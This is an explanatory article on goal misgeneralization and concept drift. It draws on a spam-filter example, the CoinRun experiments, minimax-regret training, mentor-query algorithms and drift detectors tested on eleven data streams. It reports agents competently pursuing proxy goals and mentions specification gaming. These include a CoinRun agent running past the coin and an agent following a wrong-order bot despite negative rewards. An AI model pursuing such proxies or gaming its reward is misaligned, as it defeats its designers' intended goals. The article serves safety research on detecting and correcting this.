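# Specifying goals that stay correct when deployment keeps changing

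## Goal misgeneralization, concept drift and how they connect

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an AI system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. Concept drift is change over time in the process that generates the data a system works on. AI safety researchers usually study goal misgeneralization by training a system in one environment and testing it in another. Concept drift is a topic for researchers who work on data streams, such as card payments, sensor readings or network traffic, and who expect conditions to keep changing for as long as the system runs.

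Developers typically train a model once and release it on the assumption that future data will resemble past data, and both fields respond to this practice. The assumption fails in nearly every real application, according to *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, a survey by Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025). A designer who foresees a single change can try to specify a goal that will still be correct after it. If conditions keep changing, someone also has to notice when the goal no longer fits and decide who may revise it.

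An email spam filter is a simple example for introducing the vocabulary because it has a goal, its environment changes, and its users change their minds.

### What the filter should do, and what it learns to do

The intended goal is what the designers or users want the system to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. For a spam filter, it is to keep unwanted mail out of the inbox and let wanted mail through. Designers can't train a filter on that description alone, so they supply a specified objective, which is the reward, preference data or instructions that the system actually gets. For the filter, this is a set of old messages that users marked as spam or not spam, with a score for agreeing with the marks. For a large language model, it is often a reward model, a second model trained on human judgements to score the first one's outputs. Training then produces a learned goal,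 which is the goal that best describes what the trained system pursues, judged from its behaviour. The filter need not have anything like a desire. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) counts behaviour as consistent with a goal whenever an observer can view it as performing that task well.

Suppose almost all the training mail from outside the user's address book was spam. A filter that learned "block strangers" would then score nearly as well as one that learned "block unwanted mail". The rule about strangers is a proxy, meaning that it correlates with the intended goal in some conditions but not in others. The filter could learn either rule from this data. Shah and colleagues describe the general case as two settings of a model's parameters that both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training finds depends on chance and on the model's inductive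 biases, its built-in leanings towards some solutions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) expect the proxy to be easier to learn because it uses simpler features or brings reward more often. In their best-known example, an agent playing the video game CoinRun learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

Now the user's daughter starts at a new school, which writes from an unfamiliar address, and the filter blocks every letter. The marks in the training data were right, and the filter sorts as deftly as it ever did, but it sorts by the wrong rule. That is goal misgeneralization. Two other failures would look much the same from the inbox:

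- A faulty reward. If users had pressed the spam button to clear away receipts they had already read, a filter that blocks receipts would be doing just what its specified objective rewards. Safety researchers call this specification gaming.
- Plain incompetence. If a new text encoding turned every message into gibberish, the filter would sort at random and pursue nothing in particular.

Shah and colleagues show the difference between incompetence and a wrong goal with a single agent, trained by reinforcement learning to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent avoided obstacles as well as before and kept following the bot, although it could observe the negative rewards.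 It scored far worse than random behaviour, which would usually have earned 0 or 1. A capable agent pursuing the wrong goal can do more damage than a confused one, which is the main reason safety researchers treat this failure separately.

The two papers' formal definitions differ slightly. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's behaviour, one treating the agent as an optimiser of some reward function and the other as a device that just executes a rule. If the optimiser explanation makes the observed actions more probable on average, and the agent still earns little of the intended reward, its goal has misgeneralized. Shah and colleagues drop the restriction to reinforcement learning and also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could do the task after a little tuning. The spam filter meets their definition, since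 tuning it on a few wanted emails from strangers would probably correct it.

### Virtual drift and real drift

Let X be a message with everything the filter can see of it, and Y the right answer, spam or wanted. P_t(X, Y) is the probability, at time t, of meeting message X with right answer Y. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, define concept drift as a difference in this distribution between two times, t and t + w:

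P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_{t+w}(X, Y)

The distribution has two factors, and either can move:

P_t(X, Y) = P_t(X) × P_t(Y | X)

P_t(X) gives the mix of messages that arrive, and P_t(Y | X) gives the right answer to each message. Drift is virtual when the mix changes but the right answers stay the same. For example, a school starts writing to the user, but its letters would have been wanted last year too. If the right answer to the same message changes, the drift is real, as when a user who enjoyed a weekly running newsletter gives up running and no longer wants it. Both kinds of drift often happen at once.

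Despite its name, virtual drift, the first kind, can make a model fail badly. Researchers have defined the term in several ways. In *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) settle on a version in which the correct answer for every message seen so far stays the same. The model can still fail because the new data may fall mostly where training examples were sparse and it learned the right answers only roughly, or where there were no training examples at all. By this definition, the school's letters are a case of virtual drift, and so is the standard experiment on goal misgeneralization. In that experiment, the reward function stays the same while the situations change until the model's behavior reveals that it learned a proxy.

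Whether drift is real or virtual also depends on what the system can observe. Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, trace drift to a hidden context, such as the changing moods of a recommender system's user. The user welcomes a film one evening and not the next, so the drift is real. If the system could observe the user's mood, mood would be part of X, and the drift would be virtual because the inputs would change while the rule stayed fixed. Some apparent changes of mind are therefore gaps in the data. If a filter had data showing that its user had stopped running, it might not need a new rule about newsletters.

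Drift also varies in speed. It is abrupt when the user gives up running overnight after an injury. It is gradual when the user welcomes the newsletter some weeks and finds it a nuisance in others, and the nuisance weeks become more common over some months. (Khan and Sadaoui distinguish incremental drift, which passes through intermediate stages instead of alternating between old and new.) Drift is recurring when an earlier state returns, as when the user welcomes shop offers every December and at no other time. A system that discards its old knowledge each January loses information that will be correct again in eleven months.

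### One shift or a long sequence

Work on goal misgeneralization usually involves two distributions, D_train and D_deploy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates situations that distinguish the true goal from the proxy from those that do not. Distinguishing situations make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and the most concerning case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one. For the filter, this means that hardly any wanted mail came from strangers during training, but much of it does in deployment.

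A data stream changes repeatedly rather than in a single step. It is nonstationary, meaning that its statistical properties change over time, so it is natural to describe it as a sequence D_1, D_2, D_3 and so on. The share of distinguishing cases can rise or fall from one member of the sequence to the next. At the start of the school year, the inbox fills with mail from unfamiliar schools and clubs, and the rule about strangers fails daily. By November those senders are in the address book, so the rule looks sound again and the filter would pass a test.

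Continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after deployment, does not remove the problem. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that never stopped learning in a small grid world where it earned reward by chopping trees, and where trees grew back faster when more were left standing. While the agent was still bad at chopping, chopping faster was always better. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared the trees from most of its worlds, earned almost nothing for a long time, and only then learned to leave some standing. In a variant where trees could not regrow once all were gone, it still chopped them all down, and no later learning could bring them back. The agent's own improvement caused the shift. Its whole past served as training data and its next action as the test, so continual learning tests a system repeatedly rather than once. It also makes evaluations less reliable, because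 government institutes that test models for dangerous capabilities examine a fixed snapshot, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out.

A sequence also needs a different yardstick. Regret is the best achievable reward minus the reward obtained, or, if one counts mistakes, the mistakes made minus the fewest possible. The classical version, static regret, compares the learner with the best single decision u over all T rounds. If f_t(x_t) is the loss from the learner's decision in round t, then

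static regret = Σ f_t(x_t) − Σ f_t(u)

Dynamic regret, which *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (2026) credits to Martin Zinkevich's work of 2003, lets the comparison change from round to round:

dynamic regret = Σ f_t(x_t) − Σ f_t(u_t)

Suppose a reader wants the first 100 issues of the newsletter but not the next 100. A filter that delivers all 200 makes 100 mistakes. Always blocking would also make 100 mistakes, so the best fixed rule does no better, and the filter's static regret is zero even though it was wrong about every issue in the second half. Its dynamic regret, which compares it with the best rule for each period, is 100. A filter that starts blocking after issue 110 has a dynamic regret of 10.

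No learner can keep dynamic regret low if the target never stops moving. In *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) measure this movement by the path length P_T, the total distance that the comparison decisions travel. For convex (bowl-shaped) losses, the best possible bound on regret over T rounds grows as √(T(1 + P_T)). Ignoring constants, the bound over a million rounds is about 1,400 if the path length is 1, which is almost nothing per round. If the best decision moves by one unit every round, the bound is about a million, which is too large to be useful. Wang, Zhao and Zhou also caution against using the best answer to each separate round as the standard, because the learner can then end up chasing noise, for example by treating one mistaken click on the spam button as a new preference. The sensible comparison is with the best policy (rule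 for choosing actions) for current conditions. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on changing websites, makes this comparison by measuring each episode against its own optimal policy.

However, dynamic regret takes the losses as given. If those losses come from a specified objective that no longer matches what people want, a system can track that objective closely and have very low regret while serving its users badly.

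### Where the changes come from

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) names four sources of change after deployment and uses them to argue that agents with a trustworthy reward signal should never stop learning. The middle column below gives the paper's examples, and the right-hand column applies the four sources to the filter.

| Source of change | Illustration from Behdin and colleagues | In the spam filter |
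|---|---|---|
| The agent's own actions | A recommender keeps suggesting certain content and changes what its user likes | Spammers reword whatever the filter blocks |
| Outside dynamics | Seasons, ageing hardware, market shifts | Mail from shops multiplies before the holidays |
| Evolving goals | New priorities, regulations or safety constraints | The user no longer wants the newsletter |
| Novelty | Rare, very costly events that an agent treats as impossible | A kind of fraud that no training message resembled |

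The table classifies changes by cause, whereas "real" and "virtual" classify them by what changed, so neither classification determines the other. For example, the recommender's own actions change what the user wants, so the drift is real even though no stakeholder announced a new goal. Behdin and colleagues follow the reinforcement learning convention that the reward function expresses the agent's goal, so they treat a new goal as a new reward function. The table's entry on evolving goals therefore omits a common case, in which people change what they want but leave the reward function unchanged.

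### A proxy that fails and a goal that moves

The blocked school letter and the unwanted newsletter both reach the filter's designers as complaints, and they might look identical on a chart of errors over time, but they are different problems. The school letter was blocked because a proxy stopped matching the intended goal, which hadn't changed. With the newsletter, the goal itself changed, so a filter that had matched it perfectly became wrong while staying the same. The definitions in Shah and colleagues and in Langosco and colleagues each use one fixed intended goal for both training and test, so strictly speaking they cover only the first case.

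When a proxy fails, the old labels are all still correct, but the training data lacked variety. In another of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent trained on 25-step episodes kept gathering shields after all the monsters were gone, instead of switching to apples. An agent trained with the same reward on 100-step episodes behaved correctly because it had already encountered stretches without monsters.

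No amount of varied training before launch would have taught the filter to block the newsletter, because blocking it was a mistake at that time. The old labels are now wrong, and training on them again makes the problem worse. Cossu and colleagues point out that replay, a common technique that mixes stored examples into new training, can give a model contradictory signals under real drift and stop it from settling on an answer. The remedy has to start with the specified objective, and somebody has to find out what the user now wants. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) observe in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* that the usual methods for aligning language models fix the preference data when they collect it, so the deployed model keeps optimising for that snapshot while its users change.

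Cossu and colleagues' definition of real drift suggests a simple check, at least where the user can still be asked, which is to show them old cases again. If the user still wants last year's school letters and newsletters, the goal has held and the fault is in what the filter learned. If the user now rejects a newsletter they once kept, the goal has moved. People answer inconsistently, so one reversal proves little, but a pattern of reversals would be hard to explain otherwise. Research on data streams has seldom needed such a check. Cossu and colleagues report that researchers in that field often consider the distinction between real and virtual drift to be of limited practical use, since the model needs an update in both cases. That is reasonable when fresh labels arrive with every message, but much less so when the labels themselves are out of date.

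### How little work joins the two fields

Researchers who study data streams have a standard tool called a drift detector, which monitors data or errors and raises an alarm when the stream seems to have changed. They judge it partly by its detection delay, the number of observations between the change and the alarm. An obvious experiment would be to change the surroundings of an agent with a misgeneralized goal step by step and measure how long a detector takes to signal that the proxy the agent learned no longer matches the intended goal. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this.

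Several papers come close to this. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the monitoring of deployed language models as a problem of detecting change in a stream, but it covers changes in prompts, users and model behaviour generally. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies a classical change-detection alarm to language-model agents to catch failing runs, which is a question more of capability than of goals. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) monitors the sequence of states a reinforcement learning agent visits, but it looks for changes in how the environment responds to actions. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) measures how long it takes to detect goal drift, an agent's departure during a long task from the goal it was given.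 The experimenters inserted these departures into simulated workflows, so no agent had learned a wrong goal in training.

The closest work from the safety side is *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), which studies a goal that actually misgeneralized in the game CoinRun. Its agent asks an expert for help when a situation looks unfamiliar. This might help with the school's first letter, but it wouldn't help with the newsletter, which looks exactly as it always has.

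## One change of environment: the CoinRun coin

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues used it for one of the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Their agent earned 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the level, and nothing for anything else. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The terrain and monsters varied from level to level, so the agent had to learn to jump and dodge instead of memorising a sequence of moves. The coin, however, always lay at the far right, next to a wall.

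For the test, the researchers put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent crossed the new levels competently but generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end. Going right had always led to the coin in training, and the agent had apparently learned to go right.

The agent might instead have learned to go to the wall, so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. They also examined the critic, the part of the trained system that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimates were highest just before the wall and hardly changed when a coin was visible. A single training run had therefore produced two proxies, one in the part that acts and one in the part that evaluates, and neither involved the coin.

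A success rate can hide this failure because the coin is often in the agent's way. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment, their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but a crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from dodging hazards better. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind the agent.

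### How many moved coins are enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0 to 20% of levels. Just 2% greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues scattered the training coins over only the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent then coped with coins placed anywhere. Breaking the link between the coin and the end of the level was enough, even when the training levels did not closely resemble the test levels.

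That link is harder to break in some games. In one, the agent had to find a piece of cheese in a maze, and Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a gradually larger area around one corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large.

### Choosing between two policies

An invented example shows why rare counterexamples can fail to correct a proxy. Suppose training could produce either of two policies. Policy A runs to the end of the level, and scores 1 on ordinary levels and 0 on levels with a moved coin. Policy B looks for the coin, but is a little clumsier and scores 0.98 on both kinds of level.

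Standard reinforcement learning favours the policy with the higher average score. If 1% of levels have a moved coin, A averages 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 and beats B. In general A averages 1 minus the share of moved coins, so B overtakes it once that share exceeds 2%. (This threshold follows from B's invented score, and its match with the 2% in the CoinRun experiment is a coincidence.)

Another way to choose is to compare regret on each kind of level. If a perfect player could score 1 on every level, A's regret is 0 on ordinary levels and 1 on moved-coin levels, while B's is 0.02 everywhere. The minimax regret rule picks the policy whose worst regret is smallest, which is B.

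| Levels with a moved coin | A's average | B's average | Choice by average | Choice by worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 | A | B |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.98 | Tie | B |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.98 | B | B |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.98 | B | B |

### The theorem behind the example

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a general version. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the proxy falls short of the best true score by more than a chosen amount C. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is perfect for the proxy is also perfect for the true goal, so training on it cannot discourage pursuing the proxy. The shares of distinguishing levels in training and deployment are again α and β, and scores run from 0 to 1. Real training rarely finds the exact optimum, so the theorem allows training to return any policy within a tolerance ε of the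 best.

Suppose first that training maximises the average score. If α is no larger than the tolerance ε, training may return a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best true score by more than βC. A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. Policy A is an example if α is 1% and ε is at least 0.01. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible.

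If training minimises the worst regret instead, every policy it may return is within ε of the best true score in deployment, whatever α and β are. This requires the agent to be able to see which level it is in, so that a single policy can play every level optimally and have zero regret. A policy whose worst regret is within ε of zero has regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on every mixture of levels. Conversely, any policy that is within ε of the best under every possible mixture has regret of at most ε on every level.

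In practice, a program called an adversary searches for levels where the agent's regret is high and adds them to training. As long as the agent runs past coins, levels with a moved coin have high regret, so the adversary supplies more of them. The researchers got poor results when they tried the simpler method of searching for levels with low scores. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the mazes that the adversary collected had no route to the reward. Every policy scores zero in such a maze, so the agent can't learn anything from it and its regret is zero.

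### Where the regret-based methods fell short

The researchers tested the idea in three small maze games with a mouse. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse earned reward for opening chests, and keys were usually scarce, so collecting every key was a good proxy. Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the training levels, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

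Agents given ordinary training pursued the proxy until that share reached about 10% in the corner and chest games, and about 1% in the dish game, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun does not apply to every game. At 1% in the corner game, all the regret-based methods learned to find the cheese, and some succeeded at lower shares. Even after 1.5 billion steps, ordinary training at the lowest shares in the dish game did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

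The theorem assumes an adversary that can find the worst level, but real adversaries often can't. One method could only replay levels it had already sampled, so it had few distinguishing levels to replay when they were very rare. A more flexible method also edited levels. When training contained no distinguishing levels, this method succeeded only if the researchers allowed edits that could create them.

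Regret is also hard to measure, because it requires knowing the best achievable score. The editing method succeeded at every nonzero share tested when a separate algorithm solved each maze exactly. Without that algorithm, it had to use the best score so far as an estimate. In the chest game, the agent rarely got good scores on distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimate was poor and the method did worse than ordinary training.

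The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see everything that matters about a level. There may then be no single policy that is best in every level, in which case training can't remove all the regret. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that an adversary can get stuck on such levels, and learning then stagnates.

### What worst-case regret covers when conditions drift

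The theorem concerns a single shift, but its guarantee holds for every mixture of levels, so it should also hold for a sequence of mixtures. If the share of moved coins goes from 1% to 30% and back to 1%, policy B stays within 0.02 of the best possible score throughout, without detecting the change or retraining. A designer who retrained every month to maximise the average score on that month's levels could switch back to A whenever moved coins became rare, and would then do badly when they returned. Keeping B gives up 0.01 in the months when moved coins are rare. The extension to sequences is an inference from the theorem, since the maze experiments tested each agent on a fixed distribution.

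The protection covers only levels that the adversary can produce. If a later version of the game hid coins inside crates, B's regret there could be anything up to 1. The protection also depends on the reward staying the same. If the designers decided that the character should now collect gems and leave the coins alone, B would keep collecting coins, and its regret under the old reward would still be 0.02. Minimax regret can therefore handle virtual drift among situations that the designers can generate, but not real drift, in which the right answer changes.

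### Asking for help with the moved coin

An agent that meets something outside its training could ask a person what to do. Armstrong and colleagues tried this with a single question about the goal. Their algorithm compared what it had seen in training with reward-free footage from 50 levels where the coin had been moved, and produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued both candidates without asking collected it in 65.42%. However, the method needed footage from after the change, and a later change might require another question.

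*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, from October 2024, let the agent ask for help with individual moves. The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, that chose the first agent's next move whenever it asked. The researchers compared several signals for when to ask. Some measured how unsure the agent was about its next move, and others measured how unusual the scene looked compared with training.

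Every method of asking for help beat having no help, even when the agent asked very rarely. But the agents that relied on their own uncertainty mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after they had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than relying on uncertainty and about as well as looking for unusual scenes, probably because random questions also came early in the level.

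To see how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two controllers directly on the moved-coin levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than every other method. The one given the game's image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other, given only the first agent's internal representation, asked less often with the coin visible (6.1%) than without it (13.4%) and seemed to use ledges as its cue. The researchers concluded that this representation probably did not include the coin at all, in which case the agent could hardly detect that the coin had moved. That fits the earlier finding that a visible coin made almost no difference to the critic.

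### When unfamiliar situations never stop coming

The agent in that study did not learn from the mentor's moves, so the thousandth moved coin would be as unfamiliar to it as the first, and it would never need less help. An agent that remembers the mentor's answers might eventually need less. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when this is possible.

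In their model, the agent meets one situation per round and either acts or asks a mentor with a fixed policy. Each action carries some chance of catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The agent can reuse the mentor's answers because an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as good in a similar one.

In general, if the share of rounds in which the agent asks its mentor a question falls to zero, then in the worst case the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the situations into many small regions, each with its own right action, so an answer in one region doesn't help in the next. If the number of regions grows faster than the number of questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. The situations come from a fixed distribution, so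 even without drift, a rule with endless exceptions is enough to keep an agent dependent on its mentor.

Better results are possible if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn in a precise mathematical sense. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that follows the candidate policies that have best matched the mentor so far. It queries the mentor whenever a situation is too far from the earlier ones where the mentor chose the action it is about to take, and occasionally at random. Over a long enough run, both its regret and its query rate approach zero. If the mentor's policy is suitably simple, this holds even when an opponent picks every situation, so the mix of situations can keep changing indefinitely.

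Independence may come slowly, though. Let T be the number of rounds and n the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the number of questions is

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × (1 + Dⁿ)

where D is the greatest distance between any two situations met so far. If D stays around 1, the bound for a million rounds is on the order of 100,000 questions with one dimension and 700,000 with ten. These are upper limits, and an agent might need far fewer.

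The distance D matters most in a world that keeps changing. Drift back and forth over the same range does not change D, and the agent can still ask for help less often over time. If each year brings situations further from any seen before, D keeps growing. In one dimension, if D grows in proportion to T^(1/6), or about tenfold over a million rounds, the bound reaches the number of rounds and no longer shows that the agent will ever stop needing help.

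*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to environments that the agent's actions can change permanently. Regret and the number of questions still grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

The 2024 guarantee holds only if the mentor's policy never changes, so it does not cover a change in the intended goal, such as when the spam filter user loses interest in the running newsletter. Random questions about routine mail could reveal that change, but the 2024 algorithm asks them less often the longer it is set to run.

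## Drift detectors on eleven real data streams

An agent that asks its mentor fewer and fewer questions needs another way to tell that conditions have changed. Research on data streams uses drift detectors for this. Most of them monitor a model's mistakes under a protocol called test-then-train, in which the model predicts an example's label, receives the true label before the next example, and learns from it. The detector receives a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each right one, and must raise an alarm when the 1s become too frequent to be due to chance.

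### DDM: the error rate against its best past level

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, which is still popular. After i examples, DDM computes the share of mistakes so far, p_i, and its standard deviation:

s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i)

If the stream is not drifting, a learner should make fewer mistakes as examples accumulate, so p_i + s_i should fall or level off. DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from the point where this sum was lowest, and applies two thresholds:

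- Warning: when p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2s_min, DDM starts saving examples.
- Drift: when p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3s_min, DDM replaces the model with one trained only on the examples since the warning.

If the error rate falls again after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose a spam filter has misjudged 10% of its first 1,000 messages, its lowest error rate so far. The warning threshold is then about 0.119 and the drift threshold about 0.128. If the filter starts misjudging a steady 30% of messages, the warning comes after about 50 messages and the drift alarm after about 100. If the filter had instead processed 10,000 messages at the 10% error rate, the alarm would take about 300, because the error rate p_i is averaged over the whole history and new mistakes change a longer average less. A later version, RDDM, discards old examples and, according to Khan and Sadaoui, detects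 more drifts and detects them earlier.

Gama and colleagues first tried DDM on artificial streams with known drifts. In one, the right answers reversed halfway through, and DDM cut a neural network's final error rate from 49% to 2%. On census data from a single point in time, where nothing should drift, it never raised an alarm. They also tested it on price data from the electricity market in New South Wales, Australia. A decision tree trained on the examples DDM selected got 10.4% of the last day's labels wrong, against 18.7% for a tree trained on all the examples. The researchers acknowledged that they did not know whether or when the market had drifted.

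### ADWIN: older mistakes against newer ones

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results with no fixed length. It tries different ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part, and compares the error rates μ_old and μ_new. It raises an alarm if, for some cut,

|μ_old − μ_new| > √((1/2m) × ln(4|W|/c))

Here |W| is the length of the window, and m is an average of the two parts' lengths that stays close to the shorter one. The user chooses c, and a smaller value makes false alarms rarer. The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. The average of a short part can stray further, so ADWIN requires a bigger gap when either part is short. The window grows until there is an alarm, and then ADWIN drops the older part.

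Small changes take much longer to detect than large ones. The number of examples ADWIN needs grows with the inverse square of the size of the change, so a rise in the error rate half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley: adding up excess mistakes

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, comes from industrial quality control, where E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, write it as

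S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − p_0 − δ)

where e_t is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, p_0 is the normal error rate, and δ is a tolerance for small increases. The alarm goes off when S_t reaches a threshold λ.

If p_0 and δ are both 0.01, each mistake adds 0.98 to the sum and each correct answer subtracts 0.02, though the sum never falls below zero. It therefore takes 49 correct answers to cancel one mistake, so the sum grows when mistakes are clustered.

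If the error rate jumps by Δ and stays there, the sum grows by Δ − δ per example on average, so the expected delay is about λ/(Δ − δ). Raising λ lengthens the delay in proportion, but the expected time until a false alarm grows exponentially, as Minato and colleagues note. The Page-Hinkley test is closely related to CUSUM but usually compares mistakes with their running average instead of a fixed p_0.

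### D3: a detector that uses only the inputs

DDM, ADWIN and CUSUM need true labels when they monitor errors, but the Discriminative Drift Detector (D3) does not. It keeps a window of inputs, marks the earlier ones "old" and the latest ones "new", and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier performs better than a chosen threshold, the inputs have probably changed, and D3 raises an alarm.

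D3 monitors the inputs, P_t(X), while real drift is a change in the right answers, P_t(Y | X), so D3 can detect real drift only when the inputs happen to change with it. With the running newsletter, D3's classifier could do no better than chance at telling which issues were new. D3 can also raise an alarm over a harmless change in the inputs.

### How the choice of window shapes the drift

Each of these methods compares one stretch of a stream with another. In *The Window Dilemma* (February 2026), Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl argue that the drift a detector reports therefore depends on which examples it compares, and may not match what happened in the process that generates them.

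Their example is a stream of random numbers whose average starts at 0 and rises by 1 every 10 steps until it reaches 10. A detector with 100 steps of data has to split them into an older part and a newer part. With an early split, the older part closely matches the start of the stream, but the newer part mixes everything since. A late split has the opposite fault, and a split in the middle, the usual choice, misrepresents both ends. Wherever the split falls, the averages of the two parts differ by about 5, which is only half the change from the start of the stream to its end.

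The spam filter has the same difficulty with shop offers that its user welcomes only in December. Comparing December with November shows a change, but comparing it with the previous December does not.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also call drift detection ill-posed, mainly because nobody can check the alarms. Real streams rarely come with a record of when they drifted, so researchers often treat better predictions as evidence that a detector worked. That inference is a fallacy because every alarm makes the model start again on fresh data, which can improve its predictions even when nothing drifted. In earlier evaluations, detectors that raised more alarms tended to produce better accuracy, up to a point.

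### What happened on the eleven streams

Gower-Winter and colleagues compared detectors with simpler strategies on eleven streams, including data on electricity prices, forest cover, insects, keystrokes, weather and ozone. The streams ranged from 1,600 to 581,012 examples. They tested DDM, ADWIN, two versions of D3 and another input-only detector called IBDD. They paired each detector with two simple models: Naive Bayes, which treats every input feature as separate evidence, and a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as examples arrive. After each alarm, the model started learning from scratch.

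One baseline repeated the last label, and another predicted the most common label so far. The researchers also reset the simple models on a fixed schedule, usually every 60 examples. They retrained ordinary random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, at regular intervals. One forest used only the latest batch of data, and another used all the data so far. For comparison, they included an adaptive random forest, which has a detector for each tree and replaces trees that perform badly.

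The table gives the accuracy of several strategies on three of the streams, in per cent.

| Strategy | Electricity | Insects, abrupt drift | Rialto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last label | 84.8 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Naive Bayes, never reset | 76.3 | 53.6 | 18.8 |
| Naive Bayes with DDM | 82.4 | 61.2 | 25.0 |
| Naive Bayes with ADWIN | 82.3 | 63.2 | 30.3 |
| Naive Bayes, reset on schedule | 86.3 | 54.2 | 34.9 |
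| Random forest, latest batch | 81.9 | 69.8 | 80.3 |
| Random forest, all past data | 78.2 | 63.2 | 81.3 |
| Adaptive random forest | 88.3 | 71.4 | 72.8 |

On the Electricity stream, the same market data that Gama and colleagues had used, repeating the last label beat Naive Bayes with DDM. Each label records whether the price is above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. Examples are only half an hour apart, so consecutive labels are usually the same. A model that keeps restarting on recent data benefits from this persistence even without drift.

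The fairest way to test a detector is to keep the model the same. With Naive Bayes, scheduled resets beat DDM on nine of the eleven streams but did much worse on the two insect streams. With the Hoeffding tree, DDM beat scheduled resets on seven streams. The gap between Naive Bayes and the random forests on Rialto is much larger, but it is weak evidence about detectors because forests are stronger models.

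The adaptive forest was the most consistent overall, but it could learn after every example, while the ordinary forests had to wait for their next retraining. When the researchers put it and a second online forest, which has no detectors, on the ordinary forests' schedule, an ordinary forest came first on all eleven streams. The forest trained on all past data won on eight. Old labels would have misled that forest if the right answers had changed a great deal, so most old labels probably remained useful on those eight streams.

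The comparison was somewhat uneven because the detectors ran on default settings, while the reset schedule for three streams used knowledge of the subject, such as the length of a month or a season. Gower-Winter and colleagues want methods that show where and how a stream is changing, since a yes or no gives little guidance on what to do. They do not conclude that detection is pointless.

### Benchmarks with known drifts

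A classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of how well a drift detector finds drift. Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, simulated a detector that raised alarms at random on 500 synthetic streams with known drifts. Runs with higher accuracy missed fewer drifts but tended to have more false alarms. The results on the eleven streams therefore show how useful detectors are for keeping a classifier accurate, but not how well their alarms would tell people when to review a system's goal. In that use, each false alarm would waste the reviewers' time.

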